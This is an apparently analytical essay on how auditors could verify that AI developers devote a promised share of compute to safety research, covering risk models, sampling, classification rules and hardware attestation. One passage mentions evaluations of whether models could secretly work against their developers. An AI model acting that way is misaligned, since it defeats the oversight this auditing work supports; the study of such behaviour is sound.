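Gan examines who should give up compute if safety research is to get more. In the model, a developer's compute doubles every six months. At "full speed", capability research gets 50 percent of it, safety research 5 percent and customers 45 percent. The model covers the 18 months between the arrival of AI that fully automates coding and that of AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive work.

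Danger arises in two ways. Every month that a capable model is in use brings some risk, and so does every gain in capability, however slowly it comes. The probability of a catastrophe is

*P* = 1 − exp(−*H*)

where *H* is the monthly danger added up over the whole period. Gan's companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), gives the example of a danger of 1 percent a month for a year. This adds up to 0.12, a probability of about 11 percent.

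Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, which multiplies both kinds of danger by exp(−*S*). Adding about 0.69 to *S* therefore halves all later danger, and knowledge that arrives early protects for longer. If *s* is safety's share of compute, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to

½ + ½√(*s* / 0.05)

At full speed, half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, because researchers also learn from models already in use. The other half depends on dedicated compute, with diminishing returns. Nearly tripling the share of compute that goes to safety research, from 5 to 14.8 percent, speeds up learning by only about 36 percent.

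The table shows the main results. Each plan takes its extra safety compute from customers, who lose the equivalent of about two months of service. None of the plans slows capability research.

| Plan | Safety's share of compute | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% | 75% |
| Constant higher share | 14.8% | 57.7% |
| Two stages | 25.8% for the first 30 percent of the capability gains, then 5% | 52.1% |
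| Twelve stages | Varies | 51.0% |

If the assumed probability at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the twelve-stage plan lowers it to 14 percent. *H* falls by about 49 percent in both cases, so in the model, well-timed safety compute roughly halves the danger from either assumed starting level.

Nobody has measured any of these probabilities. The AI Futures Project offered the 75 percent figure "for the sake of example" and estimated that a strict system of risk assessments could reduce it to about 40 percent. Gan applied the 40 percent to a 12-month pause and set the productivity of safety research to match. That choice assumes safety research is quite productive. If it is only a quarter as productive and the underlying dangers are unchanged, a constant safety share of 14.5 percent lowers the probability from 97.9 percent to 96.8 percent. The calculation also assumes that the danger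 ends after 18 months. If the final AI model remains dangerous, the same share lowers the probability from 99.98 percent to 99.25 percent.

The model is more useful for identifying which facts matter. Taking compute from customers reduces their service immediately, while slowing capability research delays the better models they would have later. In the baseline, taking compute from customers does less harm if they could use more than 63.5 percent of it once capability research is over. But if capability research takes more than 64 percent of compute at the start, slowing it does less harm, however much customers could use later. Gan calculates from Anthropic's filing that at least 73 percent of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, and concludes that the compute should come from capability research. Since the 73 percent includes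 free users and internal use, the research share could still be below 64 percent, and an audit could establish whether it is.

Timing also matters to an auditor because the best plans in the model put most of the extra safety compute near the beginning. A yearly average would not reveal a developer that put most of it near the end, so a quarterly figure would be much better.

### Checking a minimum instead of a limit

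A rule can also limit compute, for example by capping the size of training runs. Under such a limit, a developer gains by hiding some of its computing, so inspectors look for machines and jobs missing from its reports.

A developer required to spend a minimum share of its compute on safety research has a reason to exaggerate that share. It could label capability research as safety, claim hours that nobody used, or run pointless "safety" jobs on chips that would otherwise be idle. It could also understate its total compute. If 5 percent of its compute goes to safety and it leaves a fifth of its machines, none used for safety, out of its report, the reported share rises to 6.25 percent.

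An auditor therefore has to look for evidence that each of the developer's claims about safety hours is true, and to test the total by starting from the machines and checking that their hours appear in the records. Safety hours that the developer forgot to claim matter much less, because the omission only makes its safety share look smaller.

The proposed minimum for outside customers also has a loophole. The AI Futures Project points out that a developer could serve a company that uses the developer's models to generate training data and sends the data back. An auditor who only counted chips would count that company as an ordinary customer. The group therefore suggests that developers agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on their customers' data. If a government combined the safety minimum with a cap on capability research, mislabeling capability research as safety research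 would help a developer meet both requirements.

### From inventory to opinion

The auditor first converts hours on different chips into one unit, such as the H100 equivalent, and sets the period to be measured. If the promise has a fixed baseline, as OpenAI's did in 2023, the auditor also needs an inventory of the company's compute from the baseline date.

The rule also has to specify whether the share is of research compute or of all compute. According to Gan, Anthropic used best-effort labels for a single week to estimate that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety. If research took 73 percent of all its compute, safety's share of the total would be about 4.4 percent. A reader who saw only the 6 percent figure might then wrongly think that Anthropic had met a 5 percent minimum for total compute.

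Next, the auditor lists the machines. The developer's own list is a starting point, but the auditor needs purchase records, cloud contracts and electricity bills to find machines that the developer left out. Visits to data centres can confirm that the listed machines exist.

The auditor then compares records kept by different parties. In this illustration, a developer reports 10 million hours of safety compute in a quarter and has to meet a 5 percent minimum.

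| Record | Accelerator-hours |
|---|---|
| All computing, from the cloud providers' meters | 200 million |
| All computing, from the developer's job logs | 190 million |
| Safety research inside the company, from the job logs | 9 million |
| Compute donated to outside safety researchers, from the developer's report | 1 million |
| Donated compute that those researchers used, from their own records | 0.6 million |

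The reported 10 million hours are exactly 5 percent of the 200 million metered. But the recipients used only 0.6 million of the donated hours. If the rule counts compute only when someone uses it, the safety total is 9.6 million hours, or 4.8 percent, and the developer has missed the minimum. Dividing the same 9.6 million by the 190 million hours in the developer's own logs gives just over 5 percent. The auditor has to explain the 10 million hours missing from the logs before relying on either percentage. They could come from idle or broken machines, or from jobs that the developer never logged.

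The auditor picks machines at random, visits or connects to them at unannounced times, and compares what is running with the log. The auditor also randomly samples the hours labelled as safety and examines the job behind each one.

Finally, the auditor publishes an assurance opinion. It should give the period covered, the unit of measurement, the rule for what counts as safety research, the share of compute that went to it, the errors found in the sample, and anything the developer would not let the auditor examine. The *Annual Report 2025* of GovAI, a research organisation, describes its related work on how independent parties could assess whether AI companies keep their safety commitments. An opinion on compute would be narrower than such an assessment and could be much more exact.

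### What 300 clean samples prove

An auditor can test millions of hours with a surprisingly small sample. If a fraction *p* of the hours labelled as safety have the wrong label, the chance that *n* random draws include no errors is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 1 percent and *n* at 300, the chance of finding no errors is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049. If 1 percent or more of the labels were wrong, an auditor would find at least one error in more than 95 percent of such samples. So an auditor who finds no errors in 300 draws can state with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below about 1 percent. In the example, that is at most about 90,000 of the 9 million internal hours. One error among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6 percent.

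The size of the log hardly matters, and 300 draws would work as well for 9 billion hours as for 9 million. But the auditor has to draw hours, not jobs. Suppose the log has 1,000 jobs, and one training run accounts for half of the hours. A random sample of 300 jobs has a 70 percent chance of missing that run, while a random sample of 300 hours will almost certainly include it about 150 times, and the auditor needs to examine it only once. The developer should also hand over a fixed copy of the log before the auditor draws the sample, so that the developer can't correct only the labels that the auditor will check.

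The sample covers only logged hours. If the developer in the example used 240 million hours but left 40 million out of every record, its 9.6 million safety hours would be 4 percent of the total instead of 4.8. Every safety label in the log could still be correct, in which case the 300 draws would show no errors. Only the search for missing machines could reveal the unrecorded hours.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises a wrong label. If the auditor, or software that sorts the jobs, catches only half of the errors, a sample with no detected errors shows that the error rate is below about 2 percent. If it catches one in ten, the limit is about 10 percent. The worst case is when the developer and auditor share a mistaken rule. If both count all preference training as safety, and preference training makes up 40 percent of the safety hours, the sample will show no errors,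 no matter how many experts would object to the rule.

### What counts as safety compute

A reasonable rule for what counts as safety compute would require that a job's main purpose be to find, measure or reduce the risk of serious harm from AI, and that the developer record this purpose before the job starts. The rule also needs a way to handle jobs that serve both safety and the product, which are common. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capabilities.

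Preference training, in which developers train a model on people's choices between possible answers, makes the model less likely to give harmful advice but also more helpful and pleasant to use. An experiment that compares two ways of reducing deception could fairly count as safety research, but not the final training run, which the product needs anyway.

Interpretability research has a stronger claim to count as safety research, but understanding a model better can also help a developer improve it. Goodfire, one of the outside firms that OpenAI admitted in 2026, will analyse models during training for both debugging and alignment, according to ITPro. A developer may use the same tools on the same machines to find out why a model deceives its users, which is safety research, and why it is bad at arithmetic, which is product development.

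Running cyber evaluations, which test whether a model can break into computer systems, should count as safety research because developers use the results to decide on safeguards. But a developer could also use the same tasks to train a model to hack better, and those training hours shouldn't count. An auditor can distinguish the two by checking whether the tasks or the model's attempts later appear in training data.

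Compute is hardest to divide when a training run serves both commercial and safety purposes. A developer might train a large model for its customers and, in the same run, test whether leaving out dangerous biological information makes the model safer. Since the developer would have trained the model anyway, it is better to count only the additional compute used for the safety test, such as that needed to filter the data and train a small comparison model.

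The rule can greatly change the result. In the next table, another developer with 200 million accelerator-hours does all four kinds of work. A narrow rule counts only jobs whose only purpose is safety, and a broad rule counts every job with any safety purpose. A fractional rule counts part of each job, using assessors' estimated percentages.

| Work | Total hours | Narrow | Broad | Fractional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
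| Interpretability, for safety only | 4 million | 4 million | 4 million | 4 million (100%) |
| Cyber evaluations, with some tasks reused in training | 2 million | 0 | 2 million | 1.5 million (75%) |
| Preference training | 12 million | 0 | 12 million | 3 million (25%) |
| Shared training run | 20 million | 0 | 20 million | 1 million (5%) |
| Safety compute | | 4 million | 38 million | 9.5 million |
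| Share of 200 million hours | | 2% | 19% | 4.75% |

The developer could almost claim to have met a 20 percent promise under the broad rule, but it falls far short of even a 5 percent minimum under the narrow one. The fractional rule looks the most accurate but is the easiest to adjust. If the assessors counted 30 percent of preference training instead of 25, the total would rise to 10.1 million hours, and the developer would just meet the minimum.

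A narrow rule is best for a binding minimum because it leaves less to argue about, even though it misses some useful work. The government could set the required share lower to allow for this. The rule also rewards developers for keeping safety experiments separate from their main models, even though experiments on those models might produce the most relevant results, so the auditor should also publish the hours of mixed work without counting them toward the minimum.

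Gan's model gives another reason to concentrate on mixed work. In the baseline, a regulator that sets compute shares without knowing whether safety research also speeds up capabilities could leave the probability of catastrophe up to 5.9 percentage points higher than necessary. Finding out whether it does removes this loss, but finding out whether safety research is unproductive does not reduce it. In the cases with this side effect, Gan assumes that an hour of safety compute advances capabilities as much as a fifth of an hour of capability research. The AI Futures Project's projections use the same ratio, and neither figure was measured.

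### Publishing the research instead of classifying it

The AI Futures Project would avoid most of these judgements by making developers publish the results of research that uses safety compute. Developers would also publish the code, apart from approved exceptions such as code that reveals a model's design. Researchers could ask the auditors to let them withhold more, but the auditors would make sure that any progress on capabilities was published. A developer that used its safety compute for capability research would then pay the full cost and share the benefit with all its competitors.

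Publication can discourage cheating, but it doesn't remove the need for an audit, because a published study doesn't prove how much compute it used. A developer could publish a real safety study that took 100,000 hours and claim a million, so someone still has to match each study to the job logs. Publication also doesn't ensure that a developer chooses good research, and it is unsuitable for some work on biological weapons or cyberattacks.

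The group also acknowledges that a developer that has to publish its code may keep its most advanced methods out of safety experiments, and the findings may then not apply to the models people actually use. Its alternative is to have auditors check that the work is safety research and estimate how much the developer would gain from any capability insights. The government would adjust the minimum to account for that gain. This protects secrets better, but it brings back the classification problem and requires auditors to forecast commercial value, which they would find very hard to do.

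### What hardware can prove

Some researchers hope to replace part of the auditor's work with technical proof. Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* proposed an early design for enforcing limits on large training runs. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they held in memory, and developers would keep records of each training run that inspectors could compare with the snapshots. Authorities would also track chips from the factory, so that nobody could secretly collect enough of them for a large run.

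Hardware attestation is a related technique in which a chip uses a secret key stored inside it to sign a statement about the software it is running. An auditor who trusts the manufacturer can check the signature and confirm that a genuine chip ran a particular program. Combined with a reliable clock and a count of the work done, this would be strong evidence that the developer had not invented hours, since it could not produce a signed hour without a chip to run it on. Attestation wouldn't reveal chips that the developer had left out of the system, so it would be much better evidence for the claimed safety hours than for the total.

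In 2026 the AI Futures Project still listed these tools among technologies that governments and companies should develop. It considers auditors inside the companies sufficient for rules within one country, although software-based attestation or zero-knowledge proofs might be more robust. A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. A developer might use one to prove that its job hours add up to the reported total while keeping the list of jobs secret. For agreements between countries, the group wants stronger hardware checks such as network taps, which monitor the traffic between machines. It warns that simple versions could expose the data of a developer's customers.

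These methods can help distinguish training from serving customers. Large training runs need heavy traffic between machines, and cloud providers can often recognise the difference, according to research that Gan cites. This would help check the proposed 70 percent minimum for customers.

None of these methods can establish a job's purpose. Two teams could train copies of the same model with the same program on the same number of chips, one using examples in which the model refuses to help with a cyberattack and the other using examples in which it carries out the attack. The chips would sign identical statements about the software, and the network traffic would look the same. An auditor could tell the jobs apart by reading the training examples, but might still not know which was safety research, because safety researchers sometimes train a model to misbehave to test a safeguard. The auditor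 would also need the research plan and probably a conversation with the team.

### Whether the new outside assessors can check compute

By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both let in outside assessors, who seem well placed to have such conversations. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving them ongoing access similar to an employee's, and in November he said they had begun work. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying they can check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts".

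The assessors' task at Anthropic includes verifying that the company keeps its safety commitments, which would cover a promise to devote a minimum share of compute to safety. Anthropic is not known to have made such a promise, so the assessors may have no reason to ask about it. Employee-like access may also not be enough, since an ordinary employee may never see the company's cloud contracts. The AI Futures Project lists the ability to audit compute directly as a separate kind of access.

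Anthropic might also have no suitable accounts to show the assessors. In a filing that Gan quotes, the company says it assesses compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". The assessors could still sort the jobs themselves if the logs were good enough, but that would be a large project.

OpenAI has published more specific tasks for its outside assessors, and checking compute shares is not among them. Apollo Research will examine whether selected models could secretly work against their developers, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. ITPro reports that each assessor gets the access its evaluation needs, so none has an obvious reason to see the compute budget. OpenAI described this as a first phase and could add a compute audit later.

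No public rule requires either company to do so. In September 2026, both signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes independent auditors for the companies' internal controls. But according to Gan, the accord does not set an amount of compute for safety research, so those auditors have no share to verify.

### Confidentiality, cost and public trust

Developers have good reasons to keep some of these records private. A list of jobs could show competitors which methods a company is testing, and its total compute could reveal how large a model it plans to train. Logs from customer services may also contain personal data.

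Access can be much less useful to an assessor who needs the company's permission to publish. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice*, by a member of METR's staff, describes a 2026 study of several AI companies in which METR had to justify in advance why each piece of information it wanted to publish mattered. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the companies' answers, and the companies could redact what they had shared. For months, only a small group inside METR could discuss the evidence. The author would prefer developers to open nearly all their research, which would make it almost trivial to check whether they followed a rule, but acknowledges that this would destroy extremely valuable trade secrets.

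A compute audit needs much less openness than that, because the public can learn that a developer used 4.8 percent of its compute for safety under a published rule without seeing the job list. The auditor could report the total as a range and describe the safety work in broad categories. The AI Futures Project also suggests using AI systems as auditors, because operators can delete what the systems have seen. This could protect secrets and save time, but an independent expert would still have to test how well the AI classifies hard cases, especially if the audited company built it.

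The cost is reasonable for a large developer. If each of 300 sampled hours took two hours to examine, one person could do the work in about 15 weeks. The 10 million safety hours that the developer reported are worth $25 million at an illustrative price of $2.50 per accelerator-hour. If the inventory, site visits and specialists brought the total cost of the audit to $1 million a quarter, that would be 4 percent of the value of the reported hours. An audit on this scale would be out of proportion for a $50,000 credit grant, where a usage statement from the provider, confirmed by the recipient, would be enough.

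On balance, a large developer that wants credit for its safety compute should accept an audit. It can keep its methods secret and still let the auditor publish the share of compute that goes to safety research, the number of errors, and a list of any records the developer refused to provide. If the developer can remove these details from the report, the public has little more reason to trust the figure than if the developer had published it without an audit.
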